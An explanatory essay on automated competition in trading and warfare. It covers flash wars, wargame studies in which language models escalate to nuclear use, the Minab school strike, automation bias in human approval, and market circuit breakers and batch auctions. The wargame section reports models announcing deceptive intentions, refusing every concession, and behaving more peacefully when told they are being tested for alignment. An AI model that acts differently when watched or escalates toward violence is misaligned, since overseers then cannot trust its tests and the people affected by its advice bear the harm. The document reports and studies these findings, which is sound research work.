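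A tool that finds an enemy's launchers within minutes can give an advantage to the side that strikes first, which may destroy the launchers before they fire. The other side then has a reason to fire early. Other tools reduce this advantage. In Ukraine, drones let defenders see an assault coming, and Scharre thinks this has helped keep the front lines static. A tool's effect on the incentive to strike first therefore depends on whether it is better at finding weapons to destroy or at exposing preparations for an attack.

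### Could there be a flash war?

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can control, by analogy with a flash crash. In White's scenario, a faulty sensor leads one country's system to predict an attack with high confidence, and it strikes first. The other country's system responds automatically, and the two are at war before their leaders know there is a crisis.

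People could be involved and still fail to stop an escalation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* imagines a system that warns of tanks crossing a border and offers several responses. Commanders with only minutes to choose, and no time to verify the report, may trust the system. Competition makes it hard for one country to forgo such systems. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals adopted machines whose decisions were worse but faster.

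Fast trading programs probably made the crash of May 2010 steeper but did not start it, although White and the Center both blame the crash mainly on them. A closer military parallel would be a government ordering an attack for its own reasons, and automated systems then making the fighting spread faster than the government intended.

The comparison has other limits:

| | Stock market | War |
|---|---|---|
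| Who can pause it | The exchange can stop everyone at once | Each side can stop only its own forces |
| What can be reversed | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Nobody can reverse deaths |
| Who has a reason to restore calm | Buyers who profit from low prices | Governments that want to avoid a larger war |
| Time from decision to effect | Often less than a thousandth of a second | Seconds in missile defence, about half an hour for an intercontinental missile, and days or weeks for an army |

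A flash war would be far worse than a flash crash because there would be no referee and the damage would be permanent. The physical delays in the last row make a flash war less likely. A Tomahawk cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, aircraft need fuel and crews, and armies need roads. These delays give leaders extra time without anyone having to build it in.

Scharre expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which has the fewest physical delays. Two programs attacking each other's networks could escalate much as trading programs do, though leaders would usually still have time to decide whether to respond with missiles. Nuclear forces are a harder case because a missile's flight time already leaves leaders only minutes to decide. A false warning of a nuclear attack would be dangerous with or without AI, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983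 showed. Scharre expects it to take decades for fighting in general to become too fast for people to follow.

### Governments played by language models

No flash war has happened, so researchers have used simulations to see whether AI systems escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each govern an imaginary nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

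All five models escalated at times, often suddenly, and most did so even when there was no conflict at the start. Their nations tended to build up arms, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. According to the team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the most escalatory model was a version of GPT-4 without the human-feedback training companies use to make models safer. An army would be unlikely to use such a version as an adviser.

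That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models the same task of advising the US president in an imaginary crisis with China near Taiwan. It compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and the newer GPT-4o on nine.

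The models were sometimes more cautious than the experts. In the first half of the game, they were more likely to tell the crew to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how particular leaders will behave.

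All these models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, which could be a lie, and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and only the side responsible would know it was an accident.

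| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, by accident |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

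At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. When the game would end after a fixed number of turns, it used or threatened nuclear weapons before time ran out and won most of its games. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint failed to anticipate this. An adviser that predicts an enemy's actions from its past behaviour could make the same mistake when the enemy becomes desperate.

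The deadlines set a date on which the losing side's defeat would become permanent, but they did not reduce the time the models had to think. The result is therefore better evidence of how models act when they have a last chance to avoid defeat than of how they act when rushed. Each deadline also came with its own scenario, and Payne acknowledges that this makes the effects of deadline and scenario hard to separate completely.

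The rules probably encouraged escalation as well. In each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Conceding usually meant losing territory without gaining lasting peace. The prompts also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. But the rules can't fully explain the results, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude finished in seven turns.

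### Later tests and what they leave out

Newer studies with different designs give less alarming results. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as university students in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but only 16% to 33% in the second round. Both groups moved towards more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, although severe actions can come with reassuring explanations.

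*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 situations, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

Part of the contrast with Payne's games arises because this study counted decisions, while Payne counted games. If each leader had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, at least one would use them in almost half of all 16-turn games. In Payne's study this happened in 95% of games, so the continuing struggle in those games must also have mattered. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which suggests that a model's answers to single questions are a poor guide to how it behaves in a long crisis.

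Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asks such a model once could get advice that conflicts with the answer it would give a minute later. Asking five times would reveal the problem and take little extra time, though agreement would not prove that the advice was good.

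The models' answers also vary with the country they advise and the language they reason in. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect the countries' real policies. Some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, a difference that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates.

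Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that this was a test of their alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. A model that appears peaceful in an official safety test could therefore be more willing to recommend force in actual use. Payne's results could instead overstate models' willingness to use force if the models treated the crisis as a game to win.

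None of these experiments tests a model as part of a full advisory system. The model usually makes the decision itself, without an officer who questions it, a lawyer who objects or a government that wants to negotiate. A military system also adds its own instructions, documents and software to the model. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark had human players, so they cannot show whether a model would make a leader more aggressive. But the experiments do give armed forces good reason to test an AI adviser in long crises, with repeated questions and varied wording, before relying on it.

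### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that, with the help of Maven, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a month the number had reached 13,000.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had split the review, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. But attackers can prepare a war's first-day targets months in advance, so we can't tell from the pace of the strikes how long anyone spent checking each one. Later in the month, when the average was still about 400 a day, there was probably less time to prepare.

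By July, Cooper had reportedly told the government that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The tools may have worked as intended without bringing the war closer to an end. A slower campaign might have done no better, though, since the United States also fought long, indecisive wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan without such tools.

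### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but US officials later confirmed to reporters that American forces were involved.

Several accounts of the cause have emerged:

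- **Old information.** Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They pointed to flawed intelligence and outdated satellite images.
- **Too much reliance on AI.** The same officials said staff had relied too heavily on AI, which was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. Erfan's headline makes this sound like the only cause, which goes further than the reported findings.
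- **Too few people checking.** Bloomberg's sources also cited staffing cuts, including at the office responsible for protecting civilians. Other press reports mention warnings that the military ignored.
- **A human decision.** Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
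- **No fault in the software.** Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, as Outlook India reported in September 2026.

Most of these accounts are compatible. An old image can lead either a program or an analyst to mistake a school for a legitimate target, and checking a recent image might correct the mistake. Whether anyone checks depends on how many analysts there are and how much time they have. If the reports are right, the US military had cut some of that spare capacity before the war began. A person may also have approved the strike after seeing only what the software showed.

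The evidence needed to distinguish between these explanations had not been published by late November 2026. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that an intelligence review had been delayed. Outsiders do not know how old the image was, what Maven displayed, or how long anyone spent reviewing the target. The role of language models is also unclear. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

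A single disaster can't show whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common. That would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets were wrongly chosen, and a comparable figure for an earlier war. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. One such feature could check every proposed target against a current list of schools and hospitals in far less than the 86 seconds between strikes.

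## Does human approval keep automated competition safe?

Defenders of AI in finance and war often point out that a person makes the final decision, as David Petraeus said he believed of the Minab strike. On this view, a tool that only advises is safe to control because nothing happens until someone agrees. Approval does stop some failures. Knight Capital's faulty server could have done little damage if a clerk had needed to release each order. But reviewers also have to catch recommendations that look reasonable and are wrong. That takes time, and delay is a disadvantage in competition.

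### Forty recommendations an hour

Suppose a program sends a reviewer 40 recommendations an hour, and each takes three minutes to check properly. Each hour of recommendations needs two hours of work. The reviewer can spend 90 seconds on each one, or check half and approve the rest unchecked. Checking everything properly leaves a backlog of 160 by the end of an eight-hour day, and a recommendation arriving then waits another eight working hours. Dropping half the cases avoids the backlog but gives up whatever they would have earned. With a second reviewer, the firm would only just keep pace on average, so queues would still build up, and a firm with three reviewers pays three salaries while its rival pays one.

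To calculate the rival's advantage, suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong. A good one earns €10, and a bad one costs €100 if the reviewer misses it. A three-minute check catches 90% of the bad ones, a 90-second check 60% and a ten-second glance 10%. Each firm has one reviewer and enough recommendations to keep that reviewer busy.

| Time per check | Recommendations handled an hour | Mistakes that get through an hour | Profit an hour |
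|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20 | 0.1 | €180 |
| 90 seconds | 40 | 0.8 | €300 |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 16.2 | €1,800 |

The firm that checks least earns ten times as much as the careful one and lets through 162 times as many mistakes. Three-minute checks earn a firm more than 90-second checks only if each mistake costs it more than about €270. If a mistake does €1,000 of damage but customers bear €900 of it, the firm loses only €100, so the table still applies and the shorter checks still earn more. When firms compete to act first, the careful firm may not even earn its €180, because a rival that receives similar recommendations can act on them while the careful firm is still checking.

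Human approval can become a formality without anyone deciding to abolish it, even while the approval button and the record of who pressed it remain. If recommendations rise from 20 an hour to 320 and the firm keeps one reviewer, the time for each falls from three minutes to about 11 seconds.

### What reviewers catch

Software companies have some of the best data on repeated approval. Claude Code, a program that writes and runs computer code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and about 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the program to stop asking about system commands.

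Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' judgement would have added little to that check, since they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

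Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automated check its default, and the testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because none of their own work was at risk. People did better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but when asked at each step, they still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the program's task. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when time was short.

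The data also give a rough idea of how much output a competitor loses by requiring manual approval. Among Anthropic's business customers, users who relied on the automated check delivered about 25% more code changes than those who did not. The most productive users may have switched first, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a manager who sees a rival gain close to 25% will find manual approval hard to defend.

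### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Fatigue is one reason approval fails. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for this bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

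People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they learn its limits. But changing an answer can be reasonable. On average, participants had identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

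*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in about 8% of rounds and the public in about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Across all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, the rates of switching to a wrong answer were 3.9% and 9.0%. Military training may explain the gap, but so may experience with AI, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025.

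People can also lose by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public did so in 45.1%, but these figures probably exaggerate the problem. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject correct advice almost nine times in ten, even though they had got 77% of the practice aircraft right on their own. The rejections therefore seem to include cases where people kept their answer because it already matched the advice.

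In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a language model while they diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. If a hospital had relied on these doctors to approve the model's answers, its diagnoses could therefore have been worse than the model's own. But the doctors worked from written summaries, and in practice they would first have to question and examine the patient.

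Human approval can fail to catch an AI's mistakes, even when the person approving is an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

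Time pressure has mixed effects on how well people use AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates from tissue samples. Wrong advice led them to reverse 38 correct judgements, while good advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones, so the tool left them slightly worse off. Time pressure did not make reversals of correct judgements more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested people who wrote essays about an unfamiliar decision. When time was short, those who could use a language model from the start did best. When there was enough time, early access tended to hurt, and those who worked alone first did better. A hurried reviewer may be right to rely on the tool, even though this makes their approval a weaker independent check.

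Many of these experiments probably overstate automation bias at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with stronger effects had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign in doctors' notes that the doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's output. A trader who has to answer for losses may be similarly careful, but having to approve hundreds of orders an hour would put a trader under much the same time pressure as the online workers.

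### Petrov and the false alarm

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that he was instructed to base his decision on computer readouts. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that each second of delay left the country's leaders with less time.

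Petrov reported a false alarm. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains why. The crew could look at the satellite's picture, which showed no launch. Petrov also thought a surprise attack was unlikely and a real one would involve far more missiles. He knew the system was new and had given false alarms before. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

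Petrov's decision is the classic argument for keeping a person in charge. He used evidence and common sense that the computer lacked, and software that retaliated automatically would have started a nuclear war. But he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and believed that any of his colleagues would have passed it on as genuine. If he was right about them, the outcome depended on who was on shift, which makes human approval a poor safeguard.

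Podvig doubts that Petrov's decision prevented a war. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where officers would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they hadn't, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing back. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command that made a launch possible. If Podvig is right, review by other officers and the wait for explosions protected against war more than any one officer did.

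Petrov distrusted the system, but people may be less likely to catch errors in a more reliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. The more accurate software can still be safer overall. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches half the errors, 5% of its outputs are still wrong after review. If a better tool is wrong 2% of the time and its reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, 1.8% are still wrong, but the reviewer has corrected only 0.2% of outputs.

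### Patriot's second look

The American Patriot air-defence system needs a person's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

An air-defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars, and its crew shot the jet down. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew were acting on the computer's recommendation. Human involvement did not prevent the mistake, because the crew had little time and believed they were the target.

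Commanders then added another human check, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s. Units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the units were in automatic mode. A launcher fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

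One lesson is that the army trusted the automation too much. Hawley had warned for years that the automatic mode could not handle ambiguous situations, and he blames the army for failing to prepare crews to supervise it. A general described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The second look failed because the officer did not realise that his order approved the shot.

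The case for automation is also strong. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of the defence. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions during the main fighting, nine of them successful defences against ballistic missiles. A slower system might have let some of those missiles through. The other two firings were mistakes, which is a terrible rate, but it leaves out all the friendly aircraft that Patriot units correctly ignored. People make such mistakes without automation too. Kahn and colleagues point out that the computer on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew overruled it.

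Restricting automatic firing to ballistic missiles would not have been enough either. The system shot down the F-18 under that rule because it misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

### What makes approval meaningful

Reviewers need enough time to consider each case. An employer can hire more of them, but it is often cheaper to ask for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste, but people were at least reading the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions alternatives to approving every step, including reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions. A trading firm could have a person approve a strategy and its limits each morning, then interrupt that person only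 for orders outside the limits.

The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the tool. Petrov had the satellite picture, but the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" had a missile report from the same system that was about to fire. Where there is time, reviewers should form a view before they see the recommendation, as the essay experiment suggests. Rejecting a recommendation should also be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

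A reviewer's authority to reject an AI recommendation means little if the reviewer cannot judge it or gains from approving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore proposes using expert reviewers who do not benefit from approval and rotating them between tasks to keep them alert. It also proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If one recommendation in 100 is a planted error, a reviewer who handles 40 recommendations an hour sees about 16 planted errors in a 40-hour week. A manager who sees that the reviewer caught only two of them learns, before a real error gets through, that the approvals are a formality.

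Finally, reviewers must not lose out by taking time to check. Suppose a reviewer sees a 5% chance that an order is wrong. The mistake would cost the firm €10,000, an expected loss of €500, while holding the order for a proper check would cost €100 in lost business. The firm should want the check. But if the reviewer loses €20 of bonus for a late order and €200 for a mistake, approving costs the reviewer €10 on average and checking costs €20. Changing the bonus would solve that problem, but it would not help if a faster rival raised the cost of the delay to €600, because the firm itself would then prefer to skip the check. The firm would then hold orders for checking only if its rivals had to do the same.

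## Which rules slow a race without losing its benefits?

A rule that makes every rival wait removes the penalty for waiting. In the contest between A and B, a firm nets only 11.1 if it alone keeps its approver, but each firm nets 25 if a rule makes both keep theirs.

However, someone has to enforce the rule. While B complies, A gains 14.4 by cheating (39.4 instead of 25), so the expected penalty must exceed that. A fine of 15 is enough if inspectors catch every breach, but if they catch only one in ten, the fine must exceed 144, which is more than the prize. Stock exchanges can enforce some rules almost perfectly because they record every order and can reject any of them. Governments that promise each other to restrain their military software usually have no inspectors or fines.

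### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading automatically after a large price move. It gives slow buyers time to find cash and enter orders, as the five-second pause of May 2010 seems to have done for the E-mini.

Except late in the day, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. The rules in force during the crash of May 2010 required a larger fall and were not triggered. After the crash, regulators approved limits for single shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This rule would have delayed an order to sell Accenture for one cent.

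The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never reached the 13% limit, but it closed more than 7% down on three of those days. A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm, but the exchanges were judging their own safeguard, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. The closing prices suggest that a pause can't reverse a fall that has a real cause.

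Pausing trading in single shares can distort the prices of funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300 pauses in 471 US shares and funds. While trading in a fund's holdings was stopped, arbitrageurs could not tell what the fund was worth. Many chose not to trade, and some funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held.

China had a worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker its exchanges introduced on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

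The second fall looks like a rush to sell before the market closed. Suppose an investor needs cash today, and missing the chance to sell would cost 3% of the shares' value. When the market is down 2% and has a 2% chance of closing, waiting has an expected cost of 0.06%, so the investor can be patient. When the market is down 6% and has a 40% chance of closing, the expected cost is 1.2%, and the investor will accept a price up to 1.2% lower to sell immediately. If enough investors do so, the market reaches the 7% limit. In a theoretical model by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, a breaker also makes prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it.

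Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency, and shares fell further in January after the rule ended. But the rule's design made a rush to sell more likely, because the two limits were close together and the second shut the market until the next day. In the United States, the first two limits are six percentage points apart and each halts trading for only 15 minutes, so investors have less reason to fear missing the chance to sell.

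### Auctions instead of a queue

Circuit breakers do not affect the race for speed on ordinary days. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions to end it. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and fills them at a single price. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), traders at that price share the available quantity in proportion to their orders, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage.

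Suppose firm A's orders reach the exchange 5 microseconds before firm B's. In continuous trading, A wins almost every race. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds (100,000 microseconds), A's lead matters only when A's order makes the cut-off and B's misses it. That happens if the news arrives in the last 5 microseconds before it is too late for A to react, which is 0.005% of the interval. If A and B competed in all 537 daily races in an average FTSE 100 share, the lead would decide about one race every 37 trading days.

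The auction also reduces the profit from trading on a stale quote. In the earlier example, the first firm to take a market maker's stale quote of £10.01, for shares now worth £10.10, made £90. In an auction, the market maker has the rest of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, A and B bid against each other until the price is close to £10.10. The buyer then makes almost nothing, and the market maker gets a fair price. Because the firms compete on price, neither would have gained from a faster cable.

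*Libra* (2019), a paper on fair ways to match orders, objects that auctions need long intervals to offset small differences in speed. If the interval is L and one trader is slower by d, their orders reach the same auction with probability (L − d)/L, in which case the slower trader wins half the time.

| Slower trader's delay | Chance of winning, auction every 2 milliseconds | Chance of winning, auction every 100 milliseconds |
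|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 49.9% | Almost 50% |
| 1 millisecond | 25% | 49.5% |
| 10 milliseconds | None | 45% |

The objection is fair for very short auctions or for traders on different continents. It is weak for 100-millisecond auctions in a race like London's, where the winning margin was most often 5 to 10 microseconds. The formula also models the opportunity as a lottery, even though bidding would remove most of its value.

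Auctions held every 100 milliseconds make traders wait 50 milliseconds on average. Someone saving for retirement won't notice the delay, but an arbitrageur who buys in one market and sells in another may, because one order can go through while the other fails.

The effect of slowing an exchange also depends on the market. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange widens spreads only if news arrives often compared with ordinary investors' orders. When news is relatively rare, slowing the exchange could therefore make trading more expensive.

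### What happened in Taiwan

Researchers could study the change in reverse on Taiwan's stock exchange, one of the world's 20 largest, which held an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with Korean ones before and after the switch.

After the switch, market makers lost much more to traders who took their quotes just before the price moved. The part of the spread that covers market makers' other costs and profits shrank, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. For the less traded shares in the sample, the two effects cancelled out. Some measures of price accuracy improved and others got worse. Trading volume rose, and Indriawan and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to latency arbitrage.

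Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. The firm used Hong Kong for comparison and found narrower spreads, more liquidity, steadier prices and higher volume after the switch. It counts the extra volume as a benefit, but if much of that volume came from traders taking stale quotes, some of it cost investors money.

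The disagreement about spreads is harder to resolve. An auction has no ordinary bid and ask, so Indriawan and colleagues had to construct a spread from the orders left unfilled after each auction, and a different method could give a different answer. The switch also came at the start of the pandemic, which affected each comparison market differently. The Korean comparison deserves somewhat more weight because its results held over several periods, some well away from March 2020. Citadel Securities, a market maker, also has a commercial interest in how exchanges work. Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as long as the 100-millisecond ones in the example, so neither study shows what very short auctions would do.

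Short auctions seem unlikely to prevent crashes. Budish and colleagues told the US derivatives regulator that these auctions should make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting near the current price. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) concludes from a model of supply and demand that auctions would do little for stability unless they took place about once an hour, which would create other problems. The May 2010 flash crash fits the second view better. Waddell & Reed's program sold for about 20 minutes, and a pause of a tenth of a second would not have helped a buyer who needed several minutes to respond.

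The argument for auctions is therefore that they make trading cheaper. They could save at most the cost of the races, which the London study estimated at 17% of the cost of trading.

### Why exchanges keep the queue

An exchange that slows down alone has the same problem as a firm that keeps its approver. Exchanges earn fees on each trade, so Taiwan's higher volume was good for its exchange even if it was bad for investors. Slowing down would also reduce what exchanges earn from selling fast data and space beside their computers. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites this income as the reason exchanges have not adopted auctions.

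*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that no major exchange had made the change. In 2021 the exchange operator Cboe got permission to hold auctions on one of its smaller American exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading running alongside them. Several European trading venues also combine the two. Firms can still race in the continuous market, so these auctions protect only the investors who choose them.

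More investors have been choosing frequent batch auctions. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) cites figures from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, that show trading moving away from open continuous markets between 2022 and 2025. Some of that trading went to batch auctions, and some went to closing auctions and to firms that fill customers' orders themselves. Investors may not have switched mainly to avoid the race. Batch auctions first grew in Europe after the EU capped trading on venues that hide orders, and some traders probably wanted a substitute for those venues.

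Speed bumps, which are short delays that an exchange adds to incoming orders, are a milder remedy. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, so a firm with a 5-microsecond lead keeps it. The delay helps because IEX updates certain customers' orders immediately when prices change on other exchanges, so those orders are no longer out of date when a fast firm's order gets through. The delay doesn't protect ordinary quotes, which their owners have to update themselves.

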